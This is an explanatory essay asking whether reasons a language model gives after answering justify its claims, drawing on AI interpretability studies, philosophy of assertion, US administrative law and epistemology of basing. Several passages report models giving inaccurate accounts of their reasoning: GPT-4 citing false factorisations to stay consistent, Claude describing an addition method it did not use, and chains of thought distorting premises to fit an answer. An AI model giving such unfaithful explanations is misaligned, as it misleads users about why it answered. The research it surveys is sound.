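# Do the reasons a language model gives after the fact justify what it asserted?

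## What happens when a language model is asked to justify a claim

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people often ask them for the reasons behind a factual answer. Suppose a user asks whether 3,599 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it evenly except 1 and itself. The model says it is not. When the user asks how it knows, the model replies that 3,599 = 60² − 1 = 59 × 61.

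That reply proves the claim. Any number of the form n² − 1 is the product of n − 1 and n + 1, so 60² − 1 is 59 times 61, and a product of two whole numbers larger than 1 is not prime. A doubtful user can do the multiplication by hand without trusting the model. But the reply doesn't show whether the factorisation had any part in the first answer. The model may have worked out the factors and answered accordingly. Or it may have guessed, which would have been reasonable since about three-quarters of the odd numbers near 3,600 are not prime, and found the factors only when the user asked for a reason.

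The product 59 × 61 is a *supporting reason* for the claim, meaning a consideration that favours its truth, whether or not it played any part in the speaker's making the claim. It may also be the *operative ground*, the consideration that actually led the speaker to make the claim. An *after-the-fact reason* is one the speaker gives after making the claim, usually on request. Models nearly always give one when a user asks. The question is whether such reasons justify what the model asserted, even though they may have had nothing to do with why it made the assertion.

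A model that calls 3,599 composite may be guessing. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reports a test of the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test used 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, each the product of two primes. None had a prime factor below 30, so shortcuts such as checking the last digit wouldn't help. The number 3,599 meets these conditions. All four versions were guessing. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". The June version would therefore very probably have been right about 3,599, but out of habit and not because it had found the factors 59 and 61.

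### How a model generates the answer and the follow-up

A language model is a neural network, which *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes as layers of small units. Each unit applies a mathematical function to the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next layer. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output affects the next unit. During training, a program scores the network's output on many examples and adjusts the weights to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever's example network learns to rate loan applicants. A language model has far more weights and first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to converse with a user rather than just continue a document.

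The model takes the transcript of the conversation as input, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes how probable each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the transcript, runs the model again on the longer transcript, and repeats this until the reply is complete. If the reply about 3,599 starts with the token "No", then "No" is part of the input to every step that follows.

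The model processes the follow-up in the same way. When a user asks "how do you know?", the network runs again with the same weights on a transcript that now contains the original question, the answer and the request for reasons. Unless the model wrote out some reasoning earlier, the transcript doesn't record why it gave that answer. A good continuation is one that supports the answer already given, whatever led to it. On what one might call the *fresh-text view*, the reply is only ever new output fitted to the transcript. Experiments have to settle how far the later run can also draw on the computation behind the earlier one.

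A language model can justify a wrong answer with a false claim that it rejects when asked about that claim separately. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 500 questions about whether a number is prime, 500 about US senators and 500 about flight connections. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of its replies and ChatGPT in 98.40%. Zhang and colleagues argue that models of this design cannot settle such hard questions in the single step that produces the first token, so some of these openings are bound to be wrong. The models went on to justify their wrong openings too. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and gave the factorisation 13 × 745 as its reason, though that product is 9,685. In a new session, where it had no earlier answer to stay consistent with, GPT-4 denied that 13 divides 9,677. When shown their own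 false supporting claims in isolation, GPT-4 rejected 87.03% of them and ChatGPT 67.37%.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the models "knew" better and wrote the falsehoods to stay consistent. Later work supports only part of that. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 wrong answers from three more recent models and replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one before letting the model continue. The share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, so early text shapes later text. But putting in a *different wrong* fact helped about as much, and when asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. The questions were about obscure facts, and the models mostly lacked the correct answer. A bad after-the-fact reason can therefore come from pressure to agree with an earlier answer or from lacking the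 fact, and a user who reads only the transcript cannot tell which.

The error rates of 2023 are weak evidence about current models, but the order of events is the same in any model that answers first and explains later. Even so, the explanation isn't necessarily an afterthought. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The researchers had expected the model to improvise until the end of the line, but found that it had the rhyme word "rabbit" in place before it began the line. When they suppressed that concept, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". A model that writes one token at a time can evidently prepare material well before it appears. It could in principle have 59 × 61 in hand when it writes "No", and the transcript would look the same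 either way.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Computer scientists use two terms for this gap. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation *plausible* if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model. The reply about 3,599 is as plausible as an explanation can be, because it is a proof, but its faithfulness depends on how the model produced its answer, which the proof does not mention.

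In Anthropic's study, Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. The researchers found one path inside the network that estimated the rough size of the answer and another, working in parallel, that determined the last digit exactly. When asked how it got the result, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the 1. That method does yield 95, so the description supports the answer, but Anthropic's evidence indicates that Claude did not use it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to *explain* addition from explanations people had written, and learned to *do* addition separately, without such a guide. The company also cautions that its research method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

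Sometimes we can tell that an explanation is misleading without examining the model's internals. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" is plausible, with the options labelled A and B. It chose B, "plausible", and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the experimenters swapped the labels, it chose B again, now "implausible", and explained that midfielders do not usually take throw-ins. Each explanation seems reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the model chose B because of its position, which neither explanation mentions.

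*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) comes closer to the situation of a user who asks "how do you know?". It takes cases in which a model had abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one and, in a further turn, asks the model to justify its final answer. Among the 3,578 justifications, by far the most common kind gave reasons about the subject matter. Some appealed to other people's opinions when the prompt contained none, so those justifications cannot be faithful. The reasons about the subject matter are harder to judge. Another model sorted the replies, and the paper treats the exercise as exploratory.

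Judging faithfulness in general is hard because there is nothing to check the explanation against. In Cappelen and Dever's story, a bank turns down Lucie because a network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank can show her every calculation in the network, but she still cannot learn whether her income or her late card payments lowered the score. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) judges faithfulness by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with the concepts that actually were. To estimate which concepts were influential, the method has another model rewrite the question with one concept changed, and then measures how the answer shifts. Other tests make different assumptions, and results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring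 faithfulness as an open problem.

Faithfulness and plausibility don't necessarily conflict. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them on two sets of questions, though the sample was small and a language model scored the plausibility. Even if the correlation is reliable, it would tell a user only that a more plausible explanation is more likely to be faithful, not whether a particular explanation is.

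A model might avoid this problem by writing a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning text that comes before its final answer. The line 60² − 1 = 59 × 61 would then come before "not prime", and the answer could at least depend on it. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step, errors on the primality questions fell to 10% or less.

Even text that comes before an answer may play no part in producing it. The post on GPT-4 quotes a chain of thought about 19,997 in which the model correctly listed the primes it would have to try as divisors, then declared that none of them divides the number, without doing any division. The testers would have accepted it as clear evidence of reasoning if the model had written down the remainder each time. In an example from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered a small model towards answering "yes" to a puzzle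 about three golfers. The puzzle stated that Mel finished above Ada, but the model's reasoning reversed this premise to fit the answer, then validly concluded that Ada could have finished first.

### Holding a model to an asserter's standard

Whether an unfaithful reason is defective depends on what people who make a claim owe their hearers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, as opposed to asking whether it is or wishing that it were. Charles Sanders Peirce held that whoever asserts a proposition takes responsibility for its truth, and he compared asserting to signing a contract or swearing an oath. *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* reports his remark that a hearer would have no reason to believe a speaker who could lie without consequences. Theories that follow him are called *commitment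 accounts* of assertion. Neri Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, divides the commitment into two parts. The first, which Peirce's contract comparison brings out, is that the asserter is open to criticism if the claim proves false. The second is that the asserter must respond to legitimate challenges, such as "is that true?" or "how do you know?". Marsili calls this second part discursive responsibility, and a plainer name is the *justificatory burden*. Someone who only guesses that 3,599 is composite can answer "is that true?" with "I don't know", but someone who asserts it has to back the claim up, defer to a source or take it back.

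Philosophers dispute whether language models assert anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, note that chatbots defend, explain and retract their statements to an impressive degree, much as people do when they assert something. They also take seriously the objections that chatbots may lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, and that nobody can really penalise a chatbot for a falsehood because losing credibility does it no harm. They place chatbots' statements in a category between assertion and non-assertion, which they call proto-assertion.

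We can ask the question about reasons conditionally, without settling that dispute. People already ask chatbots "how do you know?" and act on the replies, so they treat the output as something that needs backing. If a model's output is subject to the standard that applies to a human asserter, do the reasons the model gives later meet that standard? In the case of 3,599, the question is whether the factorization 59 × 61 is enough by itself, or whether it matters that the first answer may have been a guess.

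## What counts as meeting a challenge to an assertion

### Being open to criticism and having to answer

Whether a later proof makes up for an earlier guess depends on what an asserter owes. Marsili describes two parts of an asserter's commitment, which are easy to confuse because most assertions involve both. The first is liability to criticism, which he calls *accountability* and which matters only if the claim is false. The second is the justificatory burden, which applies to true claims as well. Someone who asserts that 3,599 is composite is right, but still has to answer "how do you know?".

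Marsili shows with two examples that a speaker can be accountable for a claim without having to defend it, or the reverse. In one, a man at a dinner for co-workers says he bets that Maria and Luigi are absent because they are having an affair. If a colleague asks how he knows, he can reply that it was only a guess, so he doesn't have to defend it. But suppose he never invited Maria, and had begged Luigi to stay at the office and do some paperwork. Once the others find out, they can rightly blame him for suggesting something false, so he is accountable for the guess.

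A competitive debater is in the opposite position. Suppose she agrees to argue, as in Jonathan Swift's satire, that eating children is commendable. Her opponents may challenge each of her claims, and she has the burden of replying with arguments. But it would be inappropriate to hold her accountable for the falsity of what she says, because everyone knows she doesn't believe the thesis she is defending.

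Marsili argues that accountability gives a speaker an incentive to defend her claim, because her reputation is at risk, but doesn't oblige her to answer her hearers. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, makes the same objection to theories in Peirce's tradition, which explain assertion by liability alone. He imagines a detective who declares that he will eat his hat if Smith turns out not to be guilty. If someone produces a supposed proof of Smith's innocence, the detective must explain what is wrong with it or eat the hat. But if someone merely asks for his reasons, it isn't clear that he does anything wrong by answering "Just wait and you'll see". That reply isn't acceptable from someone who flatly asserts that Smith is guilty.

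Shapiro therefore prefers theories that build the duty to respond into assertion itself. The most important is by the philosopher Robert Brandom, and Shapiro counts John MacFarlane and Michael Rescorla among those with similar views. Brandom holds that asserting a claim gives other people permission to repeat it and draw conclusions from it, and commits the speaker to justifying it if someone challenges it.

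For Marsili, accountability concerns what others would be entitled to do, whether or not they can do it. A prank caller who lies from an isolated public phone will probably never suffer for it, but anyone who identified him could rightly blame him. This only partly answers the worry that nobody can penalise a chatbot for a falsehood, because the caller would at least lose something if people found him out.

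### Which questions the asserter has to answer

Marsili compares three questions a hearer might ask. "What makes you think that?" is about the speaker's grounds, "Is that true?" is about the proposition regardless of those grounds, and "Do you really know that?" is about both.

Someone who says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara last night" should have at least a short answer to "What makes you think that?" But he can dismiss "How do you know?" and "Do you really know that?" by saying that he doesn't know and merely thinks it likely. Someone who asserts that Luca kissed Mara can't dismiss them so easily. Marsili concludes that assertion differs from guessing in that the speaker must respond when a hearer doubts the truth of the claim, and he reserves the word "challenge" for questions that raise this doubt. "How do you know?" is a challenge in this sense, because a guesser can dismiss it and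 an asserter can't. Both it and "Do you really know that?" seem to concern the speaker's grounds as well as the truth of the claim.

So of the three questions, only "What makes you think that?" is purely about the operative ground, and guessers have to answer it too. A reason could meet every demand peculiar to assertion and still be the wrong answer to that question. The factors 59 and 61 settle whether the claim about 3,599 is true, but they correctly answer "What makes you think that?" only if they led the speaker to the claim.

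Brandom has a narrower notion of a challenge, which must be an assertion incompatible with the original one. If someone says that Prospero brought some Prosecco, then "He did not" and "No, he brought a bottle of Chianti" are challenges, but "How do you know?" and "Is that true?" are not. Marsili considers this too restrictive, since all four replies put the claim in question. The two questions create a clearer expectation that the speaker will provide grounds. But Brandom's notion has the advantage that a challenger who asserts something takes on a burden of her own, whereas anyone can keep asking "How do you know?" without taking on any burden. If bare questions count as challenges, we need some limit on which of them the speaker has to answer.

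According to Marsili, a challenge is appropriate only if the conversation hasn't already settled the answer. If someone says "I am uttering a sentence", it would be odd to ask how she knows. Marsili calls such a challenge *redundant*. The speaker has already met her burden of justification because everyone can see that what she said is true. If someone says "Eat the damn cake!", it would also be odd to ask whether that is true. Marsili calls this challenge *illegitimate* because the speaker has given a command and has no claim to defend. Only illegitimate challenges show that the speaker has no burden of justification.

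Sometimes a legitimate challenge is inappropriate because another norm overrides it. When a speaker at a funeral says that he loved Josie dearly, nobody should interrupt to ask "Is that true?" Politeness rules out the question there, but a close friend could ask it in private, so he still has the burden of defending his assertion.

The treatment of redundant challenges implies that a speaker can discharge her burden without giving a reason, as long as the truth of her claim is settled, though Marsili doesn't draw this conclusion. Someone who says "I am uttering a sentence" gives no reason and still discharges her burden. If a user had already multiplied 59 by 61 before asking the model about 3,599, "Is that true?" would also be redundant, even though the model did nothing to settle it.

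### Default entitlement and the three ways to discharge the burden

A speaker doesn't have to justify a claim before making it. On Brandom's account, hearers may treat the speaker as entitled to the claim until someone gives them reason not to. This is usually called a *default-and-challenge structure*. If speakers had to justify every claim first, they could never make one, because each reason they gave would itself be a claim that needed a reason. Under this structure, the reasons people exchange can rest on claims that nobody disputes.

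Default entitlement means that answering the question about 3,599 with a bare "No" breaks no rule. People normally give their reasons after making a claim, so giving them then is not in itself a fault. If something is wrong with a language model's after-the-fact reasons, it would have to be that the model had no such reasons, or different ones, when it made the claim.

Once a hearer makes a legitimate challenge, the speaker can justify the claim by giving reasons to believe it. Shapiro adds that she may also neutralise the challenge. Suppose she claims that 59 and 61 are factors of 3,599, and someone objects that 3,599 has no small factors. She can reply that 59 and 61 aren't small, which answers the objection without showing that they are factors.

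She can also *defer* to someone else. If a mathematician told her that 3,599 is composite, she can say so and refer any remaining doubts to the mathematician. This is the counterpart of Brandom's idea that an assertion permits others to repeat it. Marsili describes deferring as passing responsibility to someone on whose testimony the speaker is relying, so she can't properly defer to a mathematician whose opinion she looked up only after the challenge, at least not as the source of her original claim. She may, however, justify the claim with a proof she found a moment ago.

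Or she can *withdraw* the claim, which ends her duty to defend it. Withdrawing doesn't require a reason, and it doesn't imply that the claim is false. Someone who guessed that 3,599 is composite and presented the guess as a fact could say "Actually, I was guessing". She could then do the division and make the same claim again, this time with a reason she already has.

### Showing that the claim is true, or that you were entitled to make it

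Marsili holds that a response to a challenge is satisfying to the extent that it shows the asserted proposition to be true. By "shows" he means that it gives reasons good enough to settle the matter by the standards that the people in the conversation accept. If you assert over dinner that 3,599 is composite, it may be enough to say that you remember it from a list of composite numbers, but in a mathematics class you would have to give the factors.

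Answering "59 × 61" fully meets this standard. The standard sets no condition on when the speaker found the reason or whether it played any part in her making the claim. Shapiro similarly requires the speaker to cite "some warrant" for the truth of the proposition, but he doesn't specify that it must be the one she had in mind.

But people also talk of justifying a *claim*, and the word is ambiguous. A claim can be what someone claims, in this case that 3,599 is composite, or it can be the act of claiming it. We justify what someone claims by showing that it is true. We justify the act by showing that the speaker was in a position to perform it. The burden therefore has two readings:

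- On the *truth reading*, the speaker must show that what she asserted is true.
- On the *entitlement reading*, she must show that she was entitled to assert it when she did.

The same reply usually shows both that a claim is true and that the speaker was entitled to make it. If a student works out that 60² − 1 = 59 × 61 and then says that 3,599 is composite, her calculation shows both. The two readings give different results when only one of these holds. If the student guessed and found the factors only after the teacher asked, she meets the burden on the truth reading but not on the entitlement reading, because her calculation shows that she is entitled to make the claim now, not that she was entitled to make it before.

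The opposite case is a speaker with good reasons for a false claim. Marsili gives the example of Bodo, who asserted in the Middle Ages that the Sun revolves around the Earth, when scholars generally believed it and he had no reason to doubt it. Bodo can discharge his burden completely on the entitlement reading by explaining why he believed it, but he can't on the truth reading, because nothing shows a false claim to be true. Marsili treats Bodo's good reasons as an excuse. Bodo is still accountable for the false assertion, but all things considered nobody should blame him for it.

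In *Assertoric Commitments*, Kissine (2008) distinguishes theories on which asserters commit themselves to the truth of what they say from theories on which they commit themselves to having a justification for it. He places John Searle and William Alston in the first group and Brandom in the second. Brandom describes the authority of ordinary assertions as "redeemable by demonstration of warrant", which suggests that the warrant already exists when the speaker makes the claim.

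Kissine objects that people can assert things while denying that they can justify them. His example is a speaker who calls John a liar and would stake her life on it, but admits that she can't say why she thinks so. Brandom replies that we understand such assertions only as exceptions to a practice in which speakers can usually back up what they say. Kissine isn't satisfied and concludes that a speaker can cancel the commitment to having a justification. That may be right, but the speaker in his example cancels it openly. Someone who simply says "No, 3,599 is not prime" gives the hearer no such warning, so the example doesn't show that she needed no reason for saying it.

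Some evidence suggests that people distinguish whether a claim is true from whether the speaker was allowed to make it. In *The truth about assertion and retraction*, Kneer and Marsili review the experimental literature and report that people don't seem to expect speakers to make only true assertions. If so, someone like Bodo can assert a falsehood without breaking a rule. But this evidence concerns when a person may make an assertion, not what counts as an answer to a later challenge. MacFarlane also separates the norms for which assertions a person may make from the obligations that follow from making one. A defender of the entitlement reading has to connect the two by holding that a challenged speaker must show that she met the conditions for making the assertion when she made it.

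The wording of a challenge doesn't settle whether reasons found later can meet it. "How do you know?" is in the present tense, so the student who guessed can truthfully answer it once she has found the factors. To answer "How did you know?" truthfully, she would have to admit that she guessed. In most conversations people ask the first question without caring about the difference, because they assume the speaker's reasons haven't changed since she spoke.

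### When American courts accept a later reason

American law applies both standards to official decisions, and judges have explained why. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets, was reviewing plans to reorganise a utility holding company when the company's officers and directors bought 12,407 of its preferred shares. Those shares would have given them more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC approved a plan only on the condition that they surrender the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest, while other preferred shareholders could convert theirs.

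The SEC conceded that the managers had bought the shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. It based its order on a rule against such purchases by people in a position of trust, which it said the courts had already established. The Supreme Court found that they had not. The SEC's lawyers then offered a better argument, that the agency had long experience of reorganisations and that managers control their timing and so have a special advantage over other shareholders. The Court accepted that the agency might have been able to justify a prohibition this way. But it held that the agency's action must be measured "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and the agency had not given this justification when it issued the order.

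The Court treats agencies more strictly than it treats lower courts or Congress. It expressly kept a different rule for lower courts' decisions. If a trial judge reaches the correct result for a bad reason, the appeal court upholds the judgment, because it would be wasteful to send the case back for the judge to make the same decision on grounds the appeal court has already identified. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court also regularly upholds laws on grounds other than those Congress stated.

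On the two readings, an appeal court asks something like whether the judgment is right, and a court reviewing an agency asks whether the agency's own grounds entitled it to act. The Court's explanation of this difference carries over, though the comparison is loose because a legal order isn't true or false in the way that a claim about 3,599 is. An appeal court can decide a question of law for itself, so it can supply the right reason and nothing is lost. It can't supply a policy judgment that Congress has left to the agency. The Court pointed out that the same limit applies to appeals from lower courts when the result depends on a fact that only a jury may find and no jury has found. Whether a reviewer can supply the missing reason therefore depends on whether it can make the decision that the original decision-maker failed to make.

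A hearer can check some reasons but has to trust the speaker's judgment about others. Anyone can multiply 59 by 61, so it makes little difference to the hearer whether the speaker did it before giving the answer. If a doctor says that a mole is harmless, most patients can't assess her reasons and are relying on her having examined it properly. If she hadn't, a plausible explanation that she thinks up afterwards is a poor substitute. It seems reasonable to use the truth reading when the hearer can check the reason and the entitlement reading when the hearer has to trust the speaker.

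Justice Hugo Black, dissenting with two colleagues in 1943, thought the rule achieved little. He found the SEC's grounds clear enough and thought the Court was sending the case back only for the agency to use more words. Later events give his complaint some support. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp*, decided in 1947, the SEC reconsidered the matter, recast its reasoning and reached the same result, and this time the Court ruled in its favour. So the rule lets an agency act on a reason it thought of later, provided it makes a decision on the basis of that reason. This is much like withdrawing a guess and then asserting the same thing again on proper grounds.

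The U.S. Supreme Court enforced the distinction in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) protected some 700,000 people who had entered the United States as children without authorisation. In September 2017 Elaine Duke, the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended the programme on the ground that it was unlawful. After a federal court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a new memorandum repeating that DACA was unlawful. She added that its legality was at least doubtful and that there were policy reasons for ending it, such as showing that the government would enforce immigration law against everyone.

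All parties agreed that the department could end DACA, but they disputed how it had done so. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, said that an agency in this position can either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, which may rest on new reasons but must follow the procedures for new decisions. Nielsen had let Duke's decision stand, so she had taken the first option and could only elaborate on Duke's reasons. The Court refused to consider the two reasons she added. It treated even legal doubt as a new reason, since an agency that thinks a programme is illegal presumably has to act, while one that is merely unsure might choose not to. Duke's own explanation then failed because she hadn't considered keeping the protection from deportation without the associated benefits, or how far people had come to rely on the programme.

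Justice Brett Kavanaugh disagreed. According to the Federalist Society, he thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memorandum, which he believed reasonably explained the decision. According to Roberts, Kavanaugh took the rule to restrict what an agency's lawyers may say in court, not what the agency itself may say later. Roberts replied that the problem is when the reasons are given, not who gives them. If officials could add reasons at any point, those affected would have to argue against a case that kept changing, and nobody could be confident that the reasons were more than convenient positions for a lawsuit.

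Those arguments concern fairness to the people affected and trust in officials, and they apply even when the later reasons are good. They also don't require courts to find out what an official was actually thinking. Under the Chenery rule, a court looks at the grounds in the record, so an agency could satisfy the rule by recording a reason that hadn't influenced anyone's decision. Whether a speaker must make a claim *because of* her good reasons is a further question, which philosophers discuss under the name of basing.

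Agencies must also state their grounds when they act, because courts can't review a decision without knowing what it rests on. Default entitlement frees ordinary speakers from that duty. A chatbot that answers only "No" when a user asks whether 3,599 is prime has done nothing improper by the usual standards of conversation, but it has left no record of its grounds to compare with the reason it gives later.

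## Having good reasons for a claim and making it because of them

### Three ways a reason can relate to a belief

A juror may hear evidence that proves the defendant guilty and still believe in his guilt only because she dislikes his face. Her belief is true and she has good evidence for it, but it isn't based on that evidence. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, use *basing* for the relation between a belief or claim and the reasons for which someone holds or makes it. They distinguish having evidence from believing because of it, since two jurors can share the same evidence and belief while only one believes as she should. Unlike a juror who relied on the evidence, the one who dislikes the defendant's face would still believe in his guilt if the evidence turned out to be forged. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, notes that a person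 can also miss the relevance of her own evidence entirely and believe out of wishful thinking.

A good reason can help cause a belief without being its basis. In *Basing is Conjuring*, Neta describes So-Hyun, who notices a hairless dog only because her friend Adede points at it and calls it a Chinese Crested. So-Hyun then remembers that dogs like it are typically Chinese Cresteds. Adede is trustworthy and So-Hyun has evidence of this, but she doesn't trust Adede about dogs. So-Hyun *has* Adede's remark as a reason to believe that the dog is a Chinese Crested. The remark is also part of *why* she believes it, since it jogged her memory. But it isn't a reason *for which* she believes it, because she relies on her memory of the breed and not on Adede's word.

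Neta considers a test on which a belief is based on the reasons whose failure would undermine it. If So-Hyun learned that Chinese Cresteds don't usually look like this dog, she ought to become less sure, but if she learned that Adede had never made the remark, she could reasonably stay as sure as before. Neta thinks the test gives the right verdict in most cases but gets the explanation backwards, since a reason's failure undermines a belief *because* the belief is based on it. The test also misses one way a belief can be undermined, because an expert could convince So-Hyun that her evidence, though all true, doesn't support her conclusion.

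The test also works for claims. If a student multiplies 59 by 61, and so claims that 3,599 is composite, but then finds a mistake in her multiplication, she should take the claim back or check it. If she guessed and did the multiplication afterwards, the mistake doesn't weaken her guess, because she didn't base it on the multiplication.

### Stating a reason as reporting a cause

Most epistemologists who write about basing hold some version of a *causal view*, on which the reasons for a belief are whatever produced or sustains it. Leite takes William Alston as a clear example. For Alston, the ground of a belief is the mental state, such as a perception or a memory, that was an input to the process that formed the belief. The belief is justified if that ground is a highly reliable sign that the belief is true.

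In Gilbert Harman's version, a person's reasons for a belief are the considerations that figured in the reasoning behind it, which is largely unconscious. Her reasons are therefore whatever a correct psychological explanation of the belief would mention. Harman doesn't regard such explanations as strictly causal, but his view also implies that her reasons are settled before anyone challenges her, and that when she states them she is making a report about herself.

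People's reports of their own reasons can be wrong. Harman wrote that wondering whether something is one of your reasons is wondering whether it influenced your conclusion, and he doubted that anyone can ever fully identify their reasons. How often people get them wrong is a question for experiments on confabulation, in which people sincerely give reasons that did not influence them.

On the causal view, being justified in a belief is different from being able to justify it. Alston holds that a belief may be justified even if the person can't defend it, and Robert Audi compares such a person to a small child who has a good character but couldn't defend it against an attack. A person can also be able to justify a belief that wasn't justified when she formed it. A student who guessed that 3,599 is composite can prove it a minute later, but on the causal view it would be false for her to say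 that the proof is why she originally thought so.

On the causal view, it is hard to specify which causes are reasons. Titus and Carter, in *What the Tortoise Should Do*, discuss an example from Alvin Plantinga. He suddenly sees Sylvia, and the belief that he sees her rattles him so much that he drops his tea, scalds his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped to cause his belief about his leg, but it isn't his evidence that his leg hurts.

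Kevin McCain proposes a repair that requires a reason to be a *direct* cause of the belief. This rules out the spilt tea case, but it also rules out ordinary reasoning in several steps, where the starting point affects the conclusion only through the steps between. John Turri instead requires that the way a reason causes the belief manifest some of the person's cognitive traits. Titus and Carter reply with an imaginary drug that uses people's determination to make them believe running is the most important pastime for their health. Someone takes it because she believes it will make her a committed runner. That belief causes her new belief about running through her own traits, but it gives her no reason to think that running is so important.

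Titus and Carter conclude that causal accounts leave out the person's own grasp of how a reason supports the belief. They call processes that lack this grasp "widgets", even if the beliefs they produce are reliable. Requiring a further belief that the reason supports the conclusion leads to a regress, because the person must then connect that belief to the conclusion too. Lewis Carroll's tortoise traps Achilles in the same regress. Titus and Carter instead treat basing a belief on a reason as exercising a competence.

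### A lawyer who trusts his cards and a teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Keith Lehrer published the best-known challenge to the causal view in 1971. In his example, a lawyer with complete faith in tarot cards is defending a man accused of eight murders. The cards tell him that his client is innocent of the eighth. He goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated but sound argument that the client did not commit that murder, and he recognises that the argument proves it. But the crimes arouse such strong feelings that the argument alone can't convince anyone, and it wouldn't convince the lawyer either if he had no faith in the cards.

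Lehrer thought the argument gives the lawyer knowledge even though it neither produced his belief nor sustains it. On the causal view, the argument can't give him knowledge, because his belief rests on the cards. Many epistemologists have sided with the causal view, and there is a good case for it, since the lawyer would go on believing as before if someone found a flaw in the argument.

Marshall Swain tried to accommodate the lawyer by adding a hypothetical condition. On his account, a reason that didn't cause a belief can still be its basis if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been missing and the person still had both the belief and the reason. If the lawyer still believed in his client's innocence without the cards, the argument would presumably be what supports the belief. Titus and Carter object that this condition, like the simpler causal ones, is only about what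 causes what, so it too lets in processes that involve no grasp of the reasons.

The dispute is about the lawyer's belief, but his assertions raise a different question. Suppose he tells the court that his client did not commit the eighth murder, and the judge asks how he knows. He presents the argument, which the court can check. This meets his burden on the truth reading, and he has a good case on the entitlement reading too, because he already had the argument when he made the claim. He may even have made the claim *because* of the argument. A competent lawyer doesn't tell a court things he can't support. If the argument failed, he would stop making the claim in court but continue to believe it, so his assertion can have a better basis than his belief.

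The order matters, however. If he had announced the client's innocence with only the cards to go on, and then found the argument overnight, he would be in the same position as the student who guessed.

Jennifer Lackey's example, from a 2007 article on the norms of assertion, goes further, because the speaker doesn't believe what she asserts. Stella teaches nine- and ten-year-olds. She is a devout Christian who believes in creationism, and she admits that she does so on faith and against overwhelming scientific evidence. She also thinks that a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence best supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*.

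Lackey thinks that Stella does nothing wrong. Lackey proposes that an assertion is proper only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it and the speaker asserts it at least partly *because* it is reasonable to believe. Stella meets both conditions. Another teacher might know the evidence Stella knows but make the same assertion only because an inspector is at the back of the room. If a pupil asked how she knew, she could give the same answer as Stella. The pupil would learn just as much about human evolution, but the teacher would still fail Lackey's second condition.

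Stella's pupils can ask her how she knows, and she has to answer them or send them to someone who can, even if she is only passing on what biologists say rather than asserting it herself. Her case shows that an assertion can have an operative ground when the speaker doesn't believe what she asserts. So we can ask what led a chatbot to make a claim without first deciding whether it believes anything. The case also shows that the entitlement reading has a weaker form, which requires only that the speaker had good reasons when she spoke, and a stronger form, captured by Lackey's second condition, which requires that she spoke because of them.

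### Stating a reason as committing oneself to it

Leite rejects the assumption that a person who states her reasons is reporting facts that were settled beforehand. He calls it the *Spectatorial Conception*, because it makes people spectators of their own justification. The causal view is one version of it. Another is Laurence BonJour's former view that a belief is justified by its place in a coherent system of beliefs, even if the person is not intelligent enough to explain how it fits. On both views, what someone says in defence of a belief has no effect on whether it is justified.

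Leite begins with how people answer when asked what they base a belief on. They usually think about the subject and decide what supports the belief, rather than investigating how they came to hold it. We might ask someone whether he is really willing to base his belief in a suspect's innocence on a convicted felon's word, and "willing" would be an odd word if his answer only described his psychology. If he answered that, to the best of his knowledge, his reasons were such and such, we would tell him to make up his mind.

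Leite admits that a defender of the Spectatorial Conception might explain these habits away, so he also argues directly against the conception. Suppose someone weighs the considerations for and against a claim, finds that some of them decisively support it, and sincerely declares that she believes it for those reasons. In normal circumstances, Leite says, the declaration settles what her reasons are, much as a sincere "I intend to go" settles what she intends. It also exposes her to criticism, because if the reasons turn out to be bad, she has to find better ones or give up the belief. He thinks any account of what it is to base a belief on reasons must allow for both effects.

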